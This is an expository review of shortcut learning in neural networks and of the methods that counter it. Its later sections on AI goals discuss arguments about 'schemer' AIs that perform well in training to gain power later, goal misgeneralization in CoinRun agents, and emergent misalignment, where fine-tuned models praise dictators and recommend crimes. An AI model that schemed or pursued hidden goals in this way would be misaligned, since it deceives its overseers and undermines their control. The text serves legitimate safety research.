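A network that relies on one feature can often learn others if researchers change how they train it. They have tried changing the loss, training several models to disagree, erasing easy features from the early layers, redesigning the activation function and rebalancing the data. Many of these changes make the network use features it would otherwise ignore, but choosing the right feature is harder. When two features agree throughout the training data, the data do not determine which is the core feature, so every method needs some further information or assumption.

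### Penalizing large outputs

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues counter the fading influence of confidently classified examples with spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. For an example with margin m, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) m²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes the margin up with a force of 1/(1 + e^m), and the second pulls it down with a force of λm. For λ = 0.1 they balance at a margin of 1.63, where the upward push is still 0.16. Examples that the network has learned therefore keep influencing the weights.

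The penalty also favours giving every example about the same margin. In the problem with two crescents of points, a straight boundary gives distant points much larger outputs than near ones, so it fits poorly under the penalty. With spectral decoupling, the network learned a curved boundary that stayed well clear of the points. In the lazy regime, the penalty makes each example's influence on the weights evolve independently of the others, which removes the coupling behind the theorem on starvation.

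On CIFAR-10, spectral decoupling left ordinary accuracy at about 93% and raised accuracy on adversarially perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7%. On the coloured digits with reversed colours, it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as an ordinary network's. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit could outweigh them. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings with the help of the test environment, which isn't possible when the shift is unknown.

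In classifying hair colour in CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. In this test, the penalty pulled the outputs towards a target value instead of zero, with the target and the penalty's strength tuned separately for each class. Separate targets can make the network predict "blond" more often, which would help blond men, the rarest group, even if the network relied on gender as much as before. The gain may therefore not all come from learning more about hair.

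### Training models to disagree

Instead of making one network use every feature, one can train several that use different features and choose among them afterwards. Different random starting weights are not enough, as Shah and colleagues found with their ensembles. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many small classifiers at once and penalized similarity between them. A classifier's input gradient, ∇g(x), lists how much its output would change per unit change in each input value, so it indicates which parts of the input matter to the classifier. They added

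λ Σ ∇g_i(x) · ∇g_j(x)

to the loss, summed over all training examples and all pairs of classifiers. Every classifier still has to fit the training labels, so their answers agree on the training examples and diverge elsewhere.

They tested the method on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training set, each picture predicted the label. In each test set, only one did. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in the set on each test:

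| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary classifiers | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 with spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 8 with the similarity penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 with the similarity penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary training with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

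Spectral decoupling made no difference here, probably because the digit alone can give every example a suitable margin. The similarity penalty produced useful classifiers for all four pictures, but Teney and colleagues used the test results to pick the best ones. They regard the resulting accuracy as what an ideal selection method would reach.

The gains on photographs were smaller. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR), each of six activities has a typical background in training and a different one in testing. Climbing, for example, is on rock in training and on ice in testing. The accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, and spectral decoupling reached 67.0%. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best classifier's average accuracy on a style missing from the training set rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. The classifier chosen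 on PACS was also tested on another collection of photographs, to check that it was not just a lucky pick, and it did better there than the corresponding ordinary classifier.

The number of models is hard to set. With too few, one model may mix the core feature with a shortcut, and with too many, several models may each learn only part of the core feature.

Morwani and colleagues train one network, find the input directions it depends on, remove them from the data and train another network on what remains. Combining the networks made the predictions more robust to random noise in the input. The method needs no additional data, but the combined model still includes any shortcut that the first network used.

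### Disagreement on unlabelled examples

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) measures disagreement on unlabelled examples from the conditions in which people will use the network. Its method, DivDis, usually gives the network two output layers, called heads. Both learn the training labels, while an extra loss makes their answers on the unlabelled examples statistically independent, so that knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. Opposite answers would not be enough, because a head that reverses another's answers relies on the same features. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the more accurate head.

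On Waterbirds without any mismatched training pictures, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues got 33.4% from their own version of the input-gradient method, but they used only two models, far fewer than the method had used on the collages. With four labels, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128. In tumour detection on tissue slides from a new hospital, it reached 90.4%, and the best alternative reached 86.7%.

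DivDis works well only if the unlabelled examples contain a suitable mix of cases where the shortcut is right and cases where it is wrong. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data from after a distribution shift.) Let r be the share of unlabelled examples on which the shortcut is right. Suppose there are two equally common classes and one head follows the shortcut exactly. Independence then requires the other head to agree with it on half of the examples. If r is 0.5, a head that uses the core feature meets this requirement. If r is 0.8, any head that meets it must be wrong on at least 30% of all the unlabelled examples.

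*Agree to Disagree* introduces D-BAT, which instead pushes models to disagree on every unlabelled example. This suits r = 0, where the shortcut is always wrong. At r = 0.5, a model that always disagreed with the shortcut would be right only half the time.

Both methods balance disagreement against the training loss, so they need not follow these calculations exactly. But in tests on digits stacked on photographs, each did best at the predicted value of r, and its accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other values. As r approached 1, the accuracy of both fell to chance. Measuring r requires labelling some of the new examples.

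The choice of architecture and pretraining also matters. In Benoit and colleagues' standard tests on photographs, using the second-best choice lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. By changing only the unlabelled data, they could make a fully connected network succeed while a ResNet18 performed at chance, or the reverse. Using more than two models did not help much, unlike in the collage experiment, which used a different measure of diversity. These results are also optimistic, because they assume that someone always picks the best model.

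### Erasing features that are easy to read

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that simple features appear in the early layers and then crowd out others. They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's output, without changing the main network. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the early layers so that the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability. This erases the information the auxiliary network was using, so the later layers have to use what remains.

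On a set of coloured digits in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the sieve raised accuracy with randomized colours from 57.0% to 99.5%. It helped much less on digits stacked on photographs. With the digits randomized, accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training and about 95% for networks that Shah and colleagues trained on the photographs alone. With the photographs randomized, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had stopped using the digit but had not learned to recognize the photographs well.

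These results depended on the validation set, which Tiwari and Shenoy used to choose where to attach the auxiliary network and how strongly to erase features. They built this set so that only the desired feature predicted the label. When they made colour the desired feature, the same procedure kept colour rather than shape.

The sieve can also help without validation pictures that lack the shortcut. On BAR, its accuracy was 72.1% when Tiwari and Shenoy used some of the test pictures for validation and 65.8% when they used only training pictures. They list 51.9% and 35.3% for ordinary training. Part of this improvement may come from pretraining, since Teney and colleagues had reached 62.0% with an ordinary classifier on features from a pretrained ResNet-50. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ImageNet networks tend to misclassify, the sieve raised accuracy from 24.9% to 40.0%,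 again without such validation pictures.

If the core feature is the easier one to learn, the sieve may erase it. Tiwari and Shenoy guard against this by including ordinary training among the settings they compare. But when both features also agree in the validation data, researchers cannot tell from the validation error whether the sieve has erased the wrong one.

### Learning the activation function

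Fourier features and the choice of optimizer also change what a network learns first, but researchers have to pick them in advance. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues instead learn the activation function from data. They build it from straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from random weights with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the points to reduce the loss on held-out examples. Each round uses new weights and a new split of the data, which keeps the function from suiting only one network.

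Image classification hardly improved. When the search for an activation function started from ReLU, it ended close to the widely used GELU. The gains were larger for tasks in which a small change in the input should change the output abruptly, such as a regression task in which the network had to output an image's class as a single number.

Learned activation functions also helped on tabular data, such as financial records with a column for each attribute. On 16 datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learning the activation function closed the gap, and networks with a separate learned function for each column did best. The most accurate networks computed complex functions on some tables and simple ones on others, so favoring complexity everywhere would not have worked. On addition modulo 27, where the answer is the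 remainder after dividing the sum by 27, networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks.

The researchers also tested collages of a digit and a photograph, and a ReLU network again relied on the digit alone. They then learned an activation function using validation images in which only the photograph was informative. Networks with this function relied more on the photograph, but were less accurate than a network trained without the digit shortcut. After enough further training, they went back to relying mainly on the simple features, so the method needs early stopping. It also needs a validation set that already isolates the desired feature.

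### Rebalanced groups and varied environments

Changing the data can also make the shortcut less useful. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups does this with a relatively small labelled set. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. It reached 87.8% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, more than spectral decoupling. However, it requires group labels for every training and validation example, and a large network can still memorize a very small group.

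Invariant risk minimization uses several environments and favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across them. The coloured digits came from two environments. Colour matched the label more often in one than in the other, while shape was equally reliable in both. The method reached 67.1% accuracy with reversed colours. With the digits removed, it scored 49.6%, so it had made the network ignore colour, which spectral decoupling had not. The method works only if the shortcut's relation to the label varies between environments and the core feature's does not.

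More varied data don't guarantee an improvement. Tiwari and Shenoy report that on NICO, a dataset of animals in different contexts, invariant risk minimization scored 59.2% and ordinary training scored 75.9%.

### What the training data leave open

Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background then give the same answer on every picture and have the same loss, and collecting more pictures of the same kind would not distinguish them. The same pictures and labels could also be used to train a network to tell water scenes from land scenes. The background is the core feature for that task, so a method that always learned to use the bird would fail at it. Teney and colleagues make the same point about BAR, whose training labels could stand for places as easily as for activities.

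A few pictures in which the bird and background don't match, such as a waterbird in a forest, provide evidence that the label depends on the bird. But for a network that relies on the background, these pictures are indistinguishable from mislabeled ones.

Teney and colleagues say the assumption that the more complex feature is the core one holds only for some tasks. Their argument for it is that more complex tasks have more accidental patterns that are simpler than the rule the network should learn. But in a chest X-ray, a simple and obvious sign may be what the doctor wants the network to use.

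Unlabelled examples from the new conditions show which combinations of features occur, but not their correct labels. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, demonstrate this with methods that adapt a trained network to new images by making its answers more confident. They ran one such method five times on blurred ImageNet images, changing only the random seed. All five runs ended with nearly the same average uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest uncertainty had the second-lowest accuracy.

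Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the network, push them to differ from one another, and average their predictions. Accuracy improved by about 1 to 4 percentage points, though some of this gain came from averaging alone. Although blur is not a shortcut, the experiment shows that the confidence objective does not determine a single solution.

Choosing the right head does not always require a large labelled dataset. Using images of digits stacked on photographs, Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced each head. On one training image, one head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph. Someone who knows that the photograph matters could choose the right head from the heat maps for that single image.

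### When nobody knows the shortcut in advance

Some methods train without group labels but still use them to choose their settings. Lee and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy when researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and by average accuracy, which does not. The first three methods in the table give more weight to examples that a network finds difficult:

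| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Without group labels, the three reweighting methods lost between 14 and 53 percentage points. DivDis lost at most 5, though it was the least accurate method on CelebA when group labels were available. DivDis also used unlabelled images from the new conditions and labels for 16 of them.

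Group labels take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to recognize the shortcut and then annotate the examples. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) proposes automatically detecting the shortcuts a trained network uses, so that training needs no group labels.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under conditions closer to those in medicine. Most of their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had 8 training and 2 validation images. With two validation images, measured accuracy for a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on 60% of such images would score 100% about a third of the time and 0% about a sixth of the time. They found that having so few images made choosing settings and comparing models unreliable.

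One study ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred by an automatic tool. The tool makes a heat map of the pixels that influenced each answer and clusters similar maps, in the hope that each cluster reflects a different way of classifying. It had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. A method that works well with true group labels may therefore work much less well with inferred ones.

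Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, improved generalization most consistently. It alters each image enough to change the network's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. For example, if replacing water with forest makes the network classify a duck as a landbird, the altered image is added with the label "waterbird". The method can therefore work even when the original data contain no mismatched examples, and nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand. But the expert has to know the correct labels for the altered images. In experiments, a model that does not rely on the shortcut can replace the expert, but anyone who already had such a model would not need to correct the other one.

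## Simplicity arguments about the goals of AI systems

A network that relies on a shortcut has learned a different rule from the one its developers wanted, and an AI system can similarly learn a different goal. Reinforcement learning trains a system by making the actions that led to high reward more likely. Many goals could lead a system to earn high reward, and some researchers use simplicity bias to predict which of them an advanced AI will have after training.

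### From counting goals to simplicity

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the possibility of a "schemer", an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A system that wants those coins will do well, but so could one that wants as many paperclips as possible, over all time, if it understands that it is in training and expects good performance to help it make paperclips later. The same goes for staples, happiness and almost any other long-term goal. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

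If training picked at random among all the systems that earn high reward, it would probably pick a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts it, because training may favour some systems over others. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If each training step could halve the remaining options, 100 extra steps would overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, in which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

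According to the simplicity argument, if training favours simple goals, it should favour schemers. Almost any long-term goal can lead a model to scheme, so training can settle on whichever is simplest to represent. A non-schemer needs a goal close to the one the developers rewarded, which may be complicated.

### How much a simple goal saves

This argument depends on what "simple" means. One could rewrite the network's algorithm as a computer program and measure the program's length, which is close to description length, or count the parameters (mainly weights) that the network uses to encode the goal. Carlsmith warns against a third usage, in which a goal counts as simple because it is probable. Under that usage, "training favours simple goals" is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict which goals training will produce.

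Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by parameter count, because a network can use parameters saved on its goal to raise its reward in other ways. The saving looks tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters, so leaving honesty out of the goal saves at most a millionth of the total. The actual saving is smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to do well in training, and its goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. If there are 2^50 concepts, 50 bits can single out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, such as working out how good performance now serves a later goal, and Carlsmith expects this disadvantage to outweigh the saving.

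But if simplicity acts as a prior, and each additional bit halves a goal's prior probability, saving 50 bits could make a goal about 10^15 times as probable. The argument is therefore potentially strong if training has a built-in preference for goals with short descriptions, but weak if simplicity matters only by freeing capacity. In random networks, a function's probability does fall exponentially with complexity, but this is the complexity of the function's full list of outputs, not of a goal. The extra reasoning that scheming requires would also take bits to describe.

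Carlsmith also points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, it should produce the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be to maximize hydrogen, even if hydrogen had played no part in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

### Can anyone measure the simplicity of a goal?

Frequency, polynomial degree and sensitivity all describe the function from inputs to outputs. A schemer and an honest system could give identical outputs throughout training, so these measures could distinguish them only through differences in their outputs on other inputs. A system's behaviour also does not determine its goal, since different goals can produce the same behaviour.

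*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R. Any planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same behaviour as applying p to R. This makes an agent that competently pursues a goal indistinguishable by behaviour from one that wants the opposite and plans perfectly badly. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. A planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour gives an even simpler description. Armstrong and Mindermann studied how to infer human preferences, but the same problem arises for an AI whose planning method is unknown.

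*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a measure of goal-directedness for small decision problems. It counts a reward function as simple if only a few of the possible moves between states, such as 1%, carry a reward. It then compares how often a behaviour is optimal for random reward functions of this kind with how often it is optimal when every move has a random reward. This makes the simplicity of a goal measurable, but only where someone can write down all the states and moves. The paper also leaves open whether training a neural network favours goals that are simple in this sense.

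### Does counting prove too much?

Belrose and Pope reject both arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that similar reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. In one of their examples, a network learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems, so, as with the seven-bit functions, almost every function that fits the training problems is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet trained networks still generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible goals is no evidence of which goal training will find.

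They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one randomly picks the chord's endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint.

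A commenter on that post objects that human-friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling. The post's author replies that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to create a selection process that produces legs. Rarity among the possibilities is therefore weak evidence of what a selection process will produce when that process is strong and poorly understood.

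The main reply to the addition example is that it should count weight settings instead of functions. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay point out that simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complex ones, so counting weight settings correctly predicts generalization. They regard the counting and simplicity arguments as two versions of the same argument, since a short specification leaves more bits free to take any value. This is a good defence of counting as a method, but it does not show how many weight settings produce each goal. Researchers could sample seven-bit networks at random, but they have no comparable way to sample advanced AI systems and identify their goals.

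Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They suggest that it would favour overfitting, because a network that gave the same answer to every problem outside the training set would be simpler than one that generalizes. The parody fails if simplicity means description length. A program for such a function must specify which 992 problems are the training problems, which takes about 18,000 bits if they were chosen at random, far more than a program for addition needs.

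Their argument from spectral bias is stronger, but still weak. They argue that a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues, which a bias towards low frequencies would discourage. But image classifiers learn to switch abruptly between classes when the task requires it, and a cue that looks subtle to a person may produce a large change in a network's internal features. Spectral bias would be clearer evidence against scheming if someone had measured how sharply a schemer's output would have to change.

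Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith puts it at about 25% for goal-directed systems that understand their own training, partly because of arguments that do not involve simplicity. The estimates apply under different conditions, but they also differ because the known biases provide little evidence about goals.

### The agent that ran past the coin

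Small experiments can at least show which of two goals an agent acts on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

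An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident, so raw scores are misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent had learned instead. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. In a test on 950 images, whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to those values. The agent's actions fitted the goal "move right", while its estimates fitted "reach the wall". Even in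 this small system, it is therefore misleading to say that training selects a single simplest goal.

"Move right" is plausibly simpler than "get the coin", since an agent can follow it without locating anything. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback, but they measured neither property. Both goals earned the same reward in training, so the experiment shows that the agent preferred one, but not why. A stronger test would vary how hard the coin is to see while keeping it at the end of every level.

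Another of their experiments removed position as a clue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This preference for colour over shape resembles the results on availability in image classifiers, though again nobody measured how easily the agent could extract each feature.

Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents run past the coin much less often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Going by the baseline in the 2023 replication, an agent that ignored randomly placed coins in 2% of levels would lose less than 1% of its reward, so even a weak incentive can correct the goal.

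*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave a wrong goal in place if the situations that expose it are rare enough. An agent with the wrong goal then loses almost nothing on average, so this can happen without any preference for simplicity.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites the 2% result against the counting argument, because the agent learned to seek the coin even though countless strange goals also fit the randomized levels. The reply is that a schemer would behave well on every training level, so more varied levels would not rule out a schemer. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because the CoinRun agent had no understanding of its own training.

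### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned capable language models (trained them further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Edward Turner and co-workers produced the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

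One possible explanation is simplicity, since "give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". Anna Soligo, Turner, Neel Nanda and co-workers compared the broad and narrow solutions directly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the comparison showed that the broad solution was much easier to reach, judging by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the training data, and stable if it still fits when the weights are disturbed.

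This comes closer to measuring simplicity than anything in the debate about schemers, but it measures how easily a particular pretrained model can reach each solution. The broad solution could be easier to reach because its rule is shorter, or because pretraining had already taught the model most of what that solution requires.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules to look for a less harmful solution. No run behaved clearly better on other questions than another run with matching training loss. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary training favours the broad solution. But none of the schedules rewarded the model for behaving well outside finance, so the search is weak evidence of how good a narrow solution could be.

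Nadaf's experiments support the explanation based on pretraining. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model process identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The model's internal signals differed mostly along a few directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made it misbehave without any fine-tuning.

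The broad misbehaviour therefore depended on something the model could already represent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a related account: harmful training examples fit a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training shifts the model towards such characters. This account is compatible with a simplicity bias, because a ready-made character could make the broad rule simple to describe. However, removing the directions also abolished the intended narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf had no narrow solution to compare with the broad one. Nadaf also found no flat direction, along which the weights could move with almost no effect on the loss. The loss curved more steeply along the weight directions associated with the reckless character than along random ones, which counts against one simple explanation of why the broad solution is easy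 to reach.

The misbehaviour is also less general than its name suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful for more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They calculated the correlation after sorting the prompts by distance and averaging the harm scores in groups of up to 20, and they reported the best-performing layer of each model, so the relation for single prompts is probably weaker.

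The format of the training examples also mattered, since presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If models learned a single rule such as "be harmful", neither distance nor format should matter this much. The pattern looks more like the influence between similar inputs that the neural tangent kernel describes, but this remains a conjecture because Li and colleagues did not calculate the kernel.
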